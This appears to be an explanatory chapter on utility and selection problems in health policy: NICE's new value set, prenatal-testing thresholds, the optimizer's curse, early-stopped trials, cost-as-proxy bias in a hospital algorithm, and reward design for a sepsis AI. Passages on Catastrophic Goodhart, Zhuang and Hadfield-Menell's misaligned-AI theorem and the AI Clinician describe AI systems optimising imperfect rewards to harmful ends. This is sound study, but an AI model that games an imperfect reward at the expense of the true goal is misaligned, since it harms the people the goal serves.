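By December 2025 NICE was planning to change its value set at about the same time as its cost-effectiveness range. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) supplied the replacement. Between January and September 2023, interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults chosen to represent the UK population. Each adult valued ten health states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. In April 2026 NICE proposed adopting the set, and it confirmed the decision on 27 August, as Lamb (2026) reports for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

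NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) supports the change by noting that the original interviews are three decades old, the population has changed, and interviewing and modelling methods have improved. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now carry relatively more weight, mobility and self-care carry less, and pain is still the largest concern. Some of these differences may come from the new wording and interview methods rather than from any change in what people value.

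The change in the overall shape of the scale has a larger effect. Almost every state now scores higher, and bad states have risen the most, which narrows the range. Suppose a state that used to score 0.50 now scores 0.62, and a better one has moved from 0.70 to 0.75. A drug that gives patients an extra year in the worse state would have gained 0.50 QALY before and would now gain 0.62. A drug that moves patients from the worse state to the better one for ten years would have gained 2.0 QALYs before and would now gain 1.3. If the second drug costs £40,000 more than current care, its cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to about £31,000.

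Biz and colleagues estimated the real effect by rerunning the models behind 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. They converted the old utilities to the new scale with the help of a survey of 50,000 people who had filled in both questionnaires, and left everything else in the models alone. The medians were:

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
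|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Cost-effectiveness changed in the same direction for every cancer treatment, and in the opposite direction for every treatment in the last row, which includes drugs for migraine, ulcerative colitis, plaque psoriasis and alopecia. Among the life-extending treatments for other conditions, seven became more cost-effective and four became less so. The patients' health and the drugs' effects were the same as before.

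It is uncertain how much this will harm patients. NICE warns that 11 decisions cannot represent all treatments that improve quality of life. It adds that most of these drugs add so few QALYs that a small price cut could offset the change, and based on confidential prices, it does not expect a significant loss of access. The trade body's review of 71 appraisals, which Lamb describes, found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The trade body has an interest in this finding because its members sell those medicines, but NICE also has an interest in its own reform. The new set applies only to evaluations that begin after the change, and the evidence so far consists of projections.

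In its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment (EHIA)* (2026), NICE itself expects the new value set to disproportionately harm some disabled people, those whose treatments improve life without lengthening it. People with cancer, which also counts as a disability in British law, are likely to gain. NICE plans to brief its committees on the problem and remind them that they can accept other measures where the EQ-5D works badly. It defends the new set as a more accurate record of what the public values.

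Even a perfect record of that kind would show only which life people prefer for themselves, because that is what the interviewers asked. The new value set tends to favour longer survival over better quality. OHE notes that when researchers ask instead how the health service should share out its resources at the end of life, many people put better quality first. Both answers can be sincere, and expected utility theory does not settle which of them a public service should follow.

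### Prenatal testing from age 35

For decades American doctors routinely offered amniocentesis to pregnant women who would be 35 or older at delivery. In amniocentesis, a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle to look for chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome. Younger women qualified if other tests showed that their risk of having a fetus with such a disorder was as high as a 35-year-old's. The procedure sometimes causes a miscarriage, and doctors at the time estimated that risk at about 0.5%.

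Kuppermann, Goldberg and colleagues (1999), in *Who should be offered prenatal diagnosis?*, traced the age limit of 35 to four rationales involving resources and effectiveness. According to *Use of age as a threshold for recommending prenatal diagnosis is questioned*, a summary of their argument by the US government research agency AHRQ, a consensus panel recommended the limit in 1979, when laboratories were scarce. The panel also judged that testing from 35 onwards would save more money than it cost. At about 35, the chance that the fetus had a chromosomal disorder equalled the chance that the procedure would cause a miscarriage.

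That last comparison is a treatment threshold that relies on an unstated utility judgement. On the simplest reading, a woman should have the test when her chance of an affected birth, multiplied by how bad that would be for her, exceeds the 0.5% chance of a miscarriage, multiplied by how bad that would be. Comparing the probabilities alone is right only if the two outcomes are equally bad.

Kuppermann and colleagues had found that 83% of the women whose preferences they collected would have preferred a miscarriage caused by the procedure to the birth of a child with Down syndrome. The later interviews with 539 women found the same preference on average across racial, ethnic and educational groups, but individual answers varied greatly. Eligible women who had declined testing rated the two outcomes about equally.

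Grobman, Dooley and colleagues (2002), in *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, questioned 186 women at a university hospital and found a narrower gap. The average utility was 0.76 for miscarriage, and for the birth of a child with Down syndrome it ranged from 0.78 if the condition was mild to 0.65 if it was severe. Among women who wanted prenatal diagnosis, the averages were 0.79 for miscarriage and 0.73 for Down syndrome of unknown severity. If an unaffected birth has a utility of 1, these are losses of 0.21 and 0.27, so the threshold falls from 0.5% (1 in 200) to 0.5% × 0.21/0.27, or about 1 in 257.

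That is a modest correction, and the spread around the averages matters more. The standard deviation for miscarriage was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. A woman who put miscarriage at 0.9 and a Down syndrome birth at 0.6 would have a threshold of 1 in 800. One who held the reverse would have a threshold of 1 in 50. No age limit could suit both of them. (The calculation also ignores how a woman would feel about ending a pregnancy, and the value of knowing in advance for someone who would continue it.)

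These surveys are good evidence that the limit rested on a false assumption about women's preferences. They are weaker evidence of harm, because they did not count how many younger women wanted the test and went without, or how many older women had it mainly because their doctors offered it. A cost-effectiveness analysis based on more than 500 women also undermined the economic argument. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Amniocentesis/CVS cost-effective even for women under age 35 or at low risk* reports that amniocentesis cost less than $15,000 per QALY at every age, and that the result depended heavily on how much a woman wanted reassurance.

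The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists dropped the age limit in January 2007. Its *Screening for fetal chromosomal abnormalities* (2007) recommends that screening and invasive testing be available to every woman who seeks care before 20 weeks of pregnancy, with counselling on how the two differ. A woman can now set her own threshold, but she needs an accurate estimate of her risk to apply it.

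## Why does the option with the highest estimate tend to disappoint?

When a health service assesses a single treatment, noise is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high. But when the service compares several treatments and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate was unbiased. This is because a treatment can rank first because it is good or because noise raised its estimate, and often for both reasons.

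Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They describe it using "postdecision surprise", an idea from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. The surprise is the value an option turns out to have minus its estimated value. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the surprise to be negative on average. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. For example, the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

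Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let u be an option's true expected utility, meaning the figure that an analysis with unlimited time and data would produce, and let û be its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate "top" and the one with the highest true value "best". They may be the same option. Then

û(top) − u(top) ≥ û(top) − u(best) ≥ û(best) − u(best)

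The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the top one. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term is zero on average, so the first must average zero or more. The errors can have a distribution of any shape and need not be independent.

### How large the disappointment is

Suppose all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The top estimate is then too high on average by 0.56σ with two options, 1.16σ with five, and 1.54σ with ten.

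Suppose ten operations each cost £12,000 more than tablets and have a true gain of 0.40 QALY, which a trial of each operation estimates with a standard error of 0.1 QALY. None of them reaches the 0.48 QALY needed to justify that cost at £25,000 per QALY. But the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.55 QALY on average, and there is a 91% chance that at least one operation appears worth buying.

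The average disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. When one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually has the highest estimate because it is the best, and luck matters less. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with σ equal to 1. Their 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the gap between neighbouring options is 1, and 0.21 when it is 2. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05.) The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

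The effect is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If analysts use the same utility for life with arthritis when they assess two arthritis drugs, a mistake in that figure may raise or lower both estimates, so it gives neither drug an advantage over the other. The mistake can still make both drugs look better than they are.

An inflated estimate does not always mean a bad choice. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is in the naive estimate of the chosen option's value. If ten treatments looked equally promising beforehand and their trials were equally precise, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others, or when the chooser compares the top option with something whose value is better known, as with the ten operations and the tablets.

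### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. Suppose that treatments of a certain kind have true values spread around a mean *m* in a bell curve with standard deviation τ. This is the prior. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value u, given the estimate û, is proportional to

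exp(−(u − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(û − u)²/2σ²)

This is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (m − u)/τ² + (û − u)/σ² = 0, and solving for u gives the corrected estimate:

m + w(û − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight *w* is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean that remains after the correction. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it reduces this gap.

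Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.8 QALY and a standard deviation of 0.3. A large trial puts treatment A at 1.0, and a tiny one puts treatment B at 1.3.

| | Estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.09/0.10 = 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Treatment B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.09/1.09 = 0.083 | 0.84 |

The uncorrected rule chooses B, but the corrected rule chooses A. The trial of B was so noisy that B would have needed a result of almost 3.0 to match A after correction. On these assumptions, there is still about a one in three chance that B is the better treatment.

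If both estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, *w* is the same for both. The gap between the corrected estimates is then *w* times the original gap, so the ranking cannot change. But the correction can still change whether any option is worth buying. If the true gains of operations like the ten above are spread around 0.40 QALY with a standard deviation of 0.05, *w* is 0.2. A winning estimate of 0.55 then shrinks to 0.43, and the operation no longer appears to be worth its cost.

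If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the average disappointment because the corrected estimate already takes account of all the data. Which treatment ranks first depends only on those data, so learning that a treatment ranked first gives no further reason to doubt its corrected estimate.

### Trials stopped early

Clinical trials show the same selection effect over time. In many trials, a committee reviews the results before the planned end and can recommend stopping if the treatment appears clearly better. The estimated benefit fluctuates as results come in, and the committee is more likely to recommend stopping when chance has pushed the estimate up. The 2005 systematic review *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* found that such trials reported implausibly large effects, particularly when few patients had suffered the event that the treatment was supposed to prevent.

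Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared the relative risk (the event rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the control group) in 91 early-stopped trials with that in 424 other trials on the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the early-stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). So if a drug cut the risk by 20% in the other trials, the cut in the early-stopped trials would typically be about 43%. For 39 of the questions, the other trials taken together showed no statistically significant benefit. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. Once the researchers allowed for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to its size.

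Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in JAMA. Scott Berry and two colleagues argued that the comparison was circular. A trial joins the early-stopped group because its results are good, so that group was bound to look better. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that leaving early-stopped trials out of a pooled average would itself bias the average, and that analysts should instead shrink an implausibly large result. Edward Korn and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute questioned some of the matching. Bassler and colleagues had compared an early-stopped trial of trastuzumab after breast cancer surgery, which found roughly half the usual rate of recurrence or death, with a pooled relative risk of 0.80. But two of the three trials in that pool concerned cancer that had already spread. The third, in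 patients like those in the early-stopped trial, had found an even larger benefit.

Bassler and colleagues replied that the early-stopped trials still looked too good when compared with all the trials, including the early-stopped ones, with a ratio of 0.85. This ratio probably understates the problem because the exaggerated results are in both groups, while 0.71 probably overstates it.

A simulation avoids the dispute because the researchers know the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials modelled on a typical early-stopped one, with one interim look at the data. In the 4.7% of trials whose results crossed the stopping boundary, the median observed cut in risk was 55% and the median true cut was 39%. The typical overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for trials of the same treatments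 that ran to completion and found a significant benefit, and 2 for much larger trials that stopped early. The number of events had the largest effect on the overestimate, and it took about 250 events to keep the typical overestimate below 5 points.

These findings are strong evidence that small trials stopped early exaggerate benefits, but much weaker evidence that patients suffer as a result. The treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of the simulated trials that stopped early. Patients are more likely to lose out when the benefit has to outweigh serious side effects or a high price. If a drug's true benefit is two-thirds of the reported one, and its QALY gain is overstated in proportion, a drug that appears to cost £20,000 per QALY really costs £30,000. That moves it from below NICE's current range to the middle of it. Continuing a trial also disadvantages patients in the control group,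 who go without a treatment that probably works. Susan Ellenberg and two other statisticians made this point in the letters, and said that researchers should correct the estimate instead of avoiding early stopping.

### Estimating what a winner is worth

The usual 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher decided which treatment to report before seeing the results. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) developed estimates and intervals that remain valid when the treatment was chosen for its results. Its main example is JOBSTART, an American experiment in the 1980s that tested job-training programmes for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Only the San Jose programme clearly raised earnings, by more than $6,500 over two years. When the US Department of Labor tried to copy it at 12 other sites, earnings there fell by an estimated $1,135, which was not significantly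 different from zero.

In simulations based on JOBSTART, the usual method overestimated the winning site's effect nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. In the real data, however, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that Andrews and colleagues' correction for this winner's curse changed its estimate by $3 at most. They concluded that the programme really had worked better there, perhaps because of its close ties to local employers. A disappointing follow-up, such as the programme's failure in the other cities, therefore does not by itself show that the first result was luck.

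The correction calculates how large the winner's estimate would be expected to be, given that it had to beat the runner-up's. This makes little difference when the winner is far ahead, but when the two are close, the corrected estimate can be much lower and its interval very wide. In a second example, Andrews and colleagues chose the American neighbourhoods that appeared best for poor children's later incomes. The usual estimate of the gain over a typical neighbourhood was 12.3 percentile points. The correction reduced it to 8.2 points, with an average interval more than 21 points wide. A hybrid method, which guarantees accuracy only on average over all the possible winners, gave 10.3 points and an interval 3.6 points wide.

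A simpler solution is to choose the winner with half of the data and estimate its effect with the other half. This removes the bias but leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, the chosen site's true effect was 26% lower on average. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtained shorter intervals in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* by adding a little randomness to the selection, while choosing almost as well as before.

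All these methods correct the estimate for the winning option without changing which option is chosen. A health service that chose treatment B in the earlier example would learn to expect less from B, but not that it should have chosen A. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. A finance department that wants an accurate forecast may need a different correction from a committee that wants to minimise regret.

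### When a few errors are enormous

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. In practice, very large errors can be more common, for example because someone misplaces a decimal point or invents data. Suppose true values again have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.3, but one estimate in a hundred contains a gross error with a standard deviation of 3.

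| Estimate | Expected true value, no gross errors | Expected true value, 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 2.5 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.82 |

When some estimates contain gross errors, a treatment estimated at 3.0 is a worse choice than one estimated at 2.0, because an estimate of 3.0 is almost certainly a mistake and that treatment is probably about average. The treatment estimated at 2.0 is probably good, with an estimate raised somewhat by luck.

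Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. Their subject is the training of language models, in which developers reward a model for scoring well on an imperfect measure of what people want, but the theorem applies to any estimate that is the sum of a true value and an error. It has four conditions:

- The true value and the error are independent.
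- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is "subexponential", which means roughly that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it.
- Very high true values are much rarer than very large errors. Precisely, for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(true value > t)/P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then, as the chooser accepts only higher and higher estimates, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all the options. Extreme selection gains nothing over picking at random. A companion theorem gives the opposite result when large errors die away fast enough, as they do in a bell curve, and true values have no upper limit: the average true value then rises without bound. (The gross errors in the table are themselves a wide bell curve, so the expected true value would eventually creep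 up again, by about 0.01 for each extra unit of estimate.)

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues think it does fail in practice. When it fails, choosing the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases in which pushing a measure too far is useless from cases in which it harms the real goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of harm in which large errors tend to go with low true values, so selecting for high estimates drives the true value towards zero. In that example the decline is faster when enormous errors are rarer, so the harm does not depend only on how common such errors are.

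A health service may need to check a spectacular estimate more than a merely good one. The shrinkage formula above is not enough, because it assumes bell curves and always treats a higher estimate as a sign of a better treatment.

### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. If the prior is a guess, shrinkage may only replace one error with another, and a prior that is too optimistic will still leave the chooser disappointed.

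But doing without a prior also amounts to an assumption. Taking estimates at face value gives the same answers as using a prior with infinite spread, which treats a gain of 1,000 QALYs per patient as being as plausible as a gain of one. Nobody believes that about a medicine, so even a rough prior is probably better than none.

The prior often doesn't have to be exact either. In the example of treatments A and B, A stays ahead unless the prior mean is above 0.97 instead of 0.8, or the prior standard deviation is above 0.81 instead of 0.3. An analyst who is fairly sure that neither is true can choose A without settling on a precise figure. Liu and Garrison made a similar check. Their prior came from four doctors and four pharmacists, who expected half of new drugs to have no effect and 1% to cut risk by 60%. A more generous prior left the typical overestimate at 15 points, while a more pessimistic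 one raised it to 24. Early-stopped trials exaggerated the benefit under all three priors, but the size of the exaggeration depended on the prior.

Another reply is to estimate the prior from the results of many similar treatments, which is known as empirical Bayes. This needs a lot of data, and Andrews and colleagues doubt that 13 sites would be enough. Even with plenty of data, it can go wrong. In their study of neighbourhoods, the usual version, which assumes that true values follow a bell curve, reduced the winner's curse but did not eliminate it. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to make the method less sensitive to a poor prior by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

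The hardest part is deciding which treatments count as similar. If B belongs to a new class of drugs whose members gain 1.0 QALY on average, its corrected estimate is 1.02, which puts it above A after all. Someone who hopes to sell B will find reasons to put it in that class, and the tiny trial of B cannot show whether they are right. A larger trial would make the choice of class matter less, because the correction barely changes a precise estimate, whichever prior is used. But neither a larger trial nor a better prior would account for something that all the estimates leave out, such as a treatment's effect on fertility.

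## What happens when the utility function leaves out something that matters?

A formula can leave out a whole good, such as fertility, or a period of time. The UK's scheme for allocating donor livers, for example, counted survival only up to five years. Such an omission tends to do more damage the harder the chooser pursues the goods the formula counts, because they may take money and staff away from what it leaves out.

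Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies just as well to a hospital manager with a target to meet.

### How pursuing part of a goal can defeat the whole

A hypothetical clinic has 100 staff hours a week. It spends x hours on new patients and y hours on following up existing ones, so x + y = 100. Both activities have diminishing returns, and the true utility is √x + √y. The manager's target is √x, which leaves out follow-up.

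| Hours on new patients (x) | Hours on follow-up (y) | Target (√x) | True utility (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Moving from 40 to 50 hours on new patients improves both the target and the true utility. Every hour after that raises the target but lowers the true utility, which returns to its starting level at 60 hours and falls to 10 at 100. Because the target rises throughout, the manager can't tell from it that the true utility starts to fall after 50 hours. An evaluation after the first ten extra hours would find patients slightly better off, and the clinic might take that as a reason to continue. But early success may show only that the clinic started with too little of what it counts, so it does not show that the goal is right.

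In the general model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's goal includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but raising one leaves less room under a shared limit for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent improves its goal step by step and eventually reaches the highest value the limit allows.

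Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute that its utility function omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the function includes, and score higher. This may be tolerable if the lowest value is not too bad. For the clinic, the lowest value is no follow-up at all, and true utility never falls below 10.

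Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. It requires that for every level of utility *u*, however low, the set of feasible states at least as good as *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds, then for each incomplete goal and each *u*, there is a floor for an uncounted attribute low enough that pursuing the goal to the limit brings true utility down to *u* or below. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, an agent can push at least one incomplete goal to the limit without true utility settling below *u*.

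Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if three things are true:

- The value of a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero.
- The utilities of the attributes simply add up, and so do their resource costs.
- An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

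The clinic also has diminishing returns, and it avoids disaster only because having no follow-up does limited harm. If follow-up were a matter of life and death, so that true utility was ln x + ln y, that utility would fall without limit as y approached zero.

The theorem does not establish when pursuing an incomplete goal starts to do harm, and a real institution may stop long before it reaches the limit. The theorem also assumes that the agent can convert anything its goal omits into more of what the goal includes. A clinic with idle staff could see more new patients without cutting follow-up, so a target that omitted follow-up would do no harm until the spare hours ran out. The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about an incomplete goal pursued hard under a tight budget, but a weaker one when the target is modest and the service has spare capacity.

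### When cost stands in for need

The clinic's manager could have noticed that the target ignored follow-up. An omission is harder to notice when people use a stand-in measure, a quantity they measure and maximise in place of the good they want, because the measure can seem to cover everything. In the best-documented medical example, the cost of a patient's care stands in for how much care the patient needs.

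Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

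The researchers had the scores, the data used to calculate them and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all with insurance. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

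The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Around the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they used more emergency care and dialysis. Possible reasons include poverty, distance, distrust and discrimination by doctors. Because cost leaves out the care that people needed but did not get, the software underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

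The researchers estimated the effect of the gap by simulating a selection without it. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is probably more than any real replacement could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions and software has to predict them. The researchers also trained three predictors of their own, alike except for what they predicted. These are the results for the patients whom each predictor ranked in the top 3%:

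| Predicted quantity | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted quantity nearly doubled the Black share, while the groups' shares of costs and illness changed much less. Someone checking only overall accuracy could have defended any of the three choices. Better data would not necessarily have helped. Data showing that people in one district rarely see specialists, for example, would let a model predict their costs more accurately, but the model would then rank them further behind equally sick people elsewhere.

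Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

This is strong evidence that the software put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones for a scarce service, but the evidence that it harmed their health is indirect. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that such programmes improve outcomes, but they did not track the patients who missed out. The sickest patients also don't always benefit most from extra help. Predicting cost made some sense too, since one purpose of the programme was to save money.

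### What changed after the study

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national sample of 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting an index that combined health with cost, keeping the rest of the software's design the same and still excluding race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include improvements of this kind in a later version, and NIHCM's *Research Insights* notes that they offered other organisations free help in removing bias from their algorithms.

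In a letter dated 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth, which owned the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that UnitedHealth defended the product.

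The federal government has since strengthened some protections against discrimination in health care and weakened others. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) has a section on discrimination in the use of tools that support decisions about patient care, but it does not cover tools for administration or billing, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The most natural objection to software that never used race is that it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses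 what the change could mean for health care.

Under another federal rule, published in October 2026 and due to take effect on 28 December, developers of certified health record software will no longer have to supply "source attributes" (details of how a decision support tool was built) or follow the risk management requirements for predictive tools (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). Developers still have to consider discrimination law, as the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out. But a hospital may find it harder to learn that a tool predicts cost when the hospital wants it to predict need.

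Researchers have looked for quicker ways to find such problems. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a measure based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it gets more data. They aim to correct bias in the dataset instead of adjusting the finished model.

### Learning to treat sepsis from survival alone

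The cost software ranked patients, and people decided what to do for them. A system that recommends doses comes closer to applying the expected utility rule directly. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers published in 2018 for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about how much of each to give.

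The system used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state a patient might be in, and the reward serves as the utility function. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in a later account, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that they worked from intensive care data. The system sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 actions in each (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died, with nothing in between.

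Survival is a far better goal than cost, but it is still incomplete. If two treatments saved equally many patients and one left more of the survivors on dialysis, both would get the same reward. The worse treatment would even get a higher reward if it saved slightly more lives, however many survivors it disabled.

According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), the critics' main finding in their 2019 critique suggested that such a system may learn to recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. Doctors' usual actions with these patients have reliably low values because many of the patients die. Rarer actions may have high values simply because the estimates are noisy.

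Suppose 40% of patients in a severe state survive, whatever doctors do. A common treatment then has a value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and thousands of records confirm it. If doctors have tried ten unusual treatments on five patients each, there is about a 60% chance that at least four of the five survived with at least one of them. That treatment's estimated value would then be +60 or more, and the policy would recommend it. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to lead to disappointment, and here it affects severely ill patients. A reward that depends only on survival makes the problem worse, because a single result at the end is the only evidence about every dose given before it.

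These criticisms concern a policy that researchers learned from past records. They show that following it could have been dangerous, not that it harmed anyone. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, for example, presented the system's recommendations to clinicians alongside historical patient data to study how clinicians would respond. The cost software, by contrast, was helping to select real patients when Obermeyer and colleagues studied it.

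### Richer rewards and their own omissions

Researchers have since tried to design better rewards. *TECM* (2025), on heparin for sepsis in surgical patients, argues that medicine needs more than rewards based only on the final result. *medR* (2026), which automates the design of rewards, compares its results with those of three hand-made designs. The first rewards only survival, using the same ±100. The second, for sepsis, uses only the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The third is a weighted combination of immediate and final results, which *medR* describes as the best of the three.

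*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) specifies a combined reward in full. The final reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death. At each step, the system loses 0.125 for every point the SOFA score worsens, 0.025 if the score is above zero and does not change, and 2 × tanh(Δ) if blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, rises by Δ. The penalty for breaking a sepsis guideline is a fixed 10.

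These numbers amount to utility judgements. A one-unit rise in lactate subtracts about 1.5 points, three times as much as a four-point worsening in the SOFA score. The 10-point penalty for breaking a guideline is a third of the 30-point gap between survival and death. So, leaving aside the smaller step-by-step rewards, breaking a guideline is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points. A doctor could reasonably dispute each ratio, and none comes from asking patients what they value.

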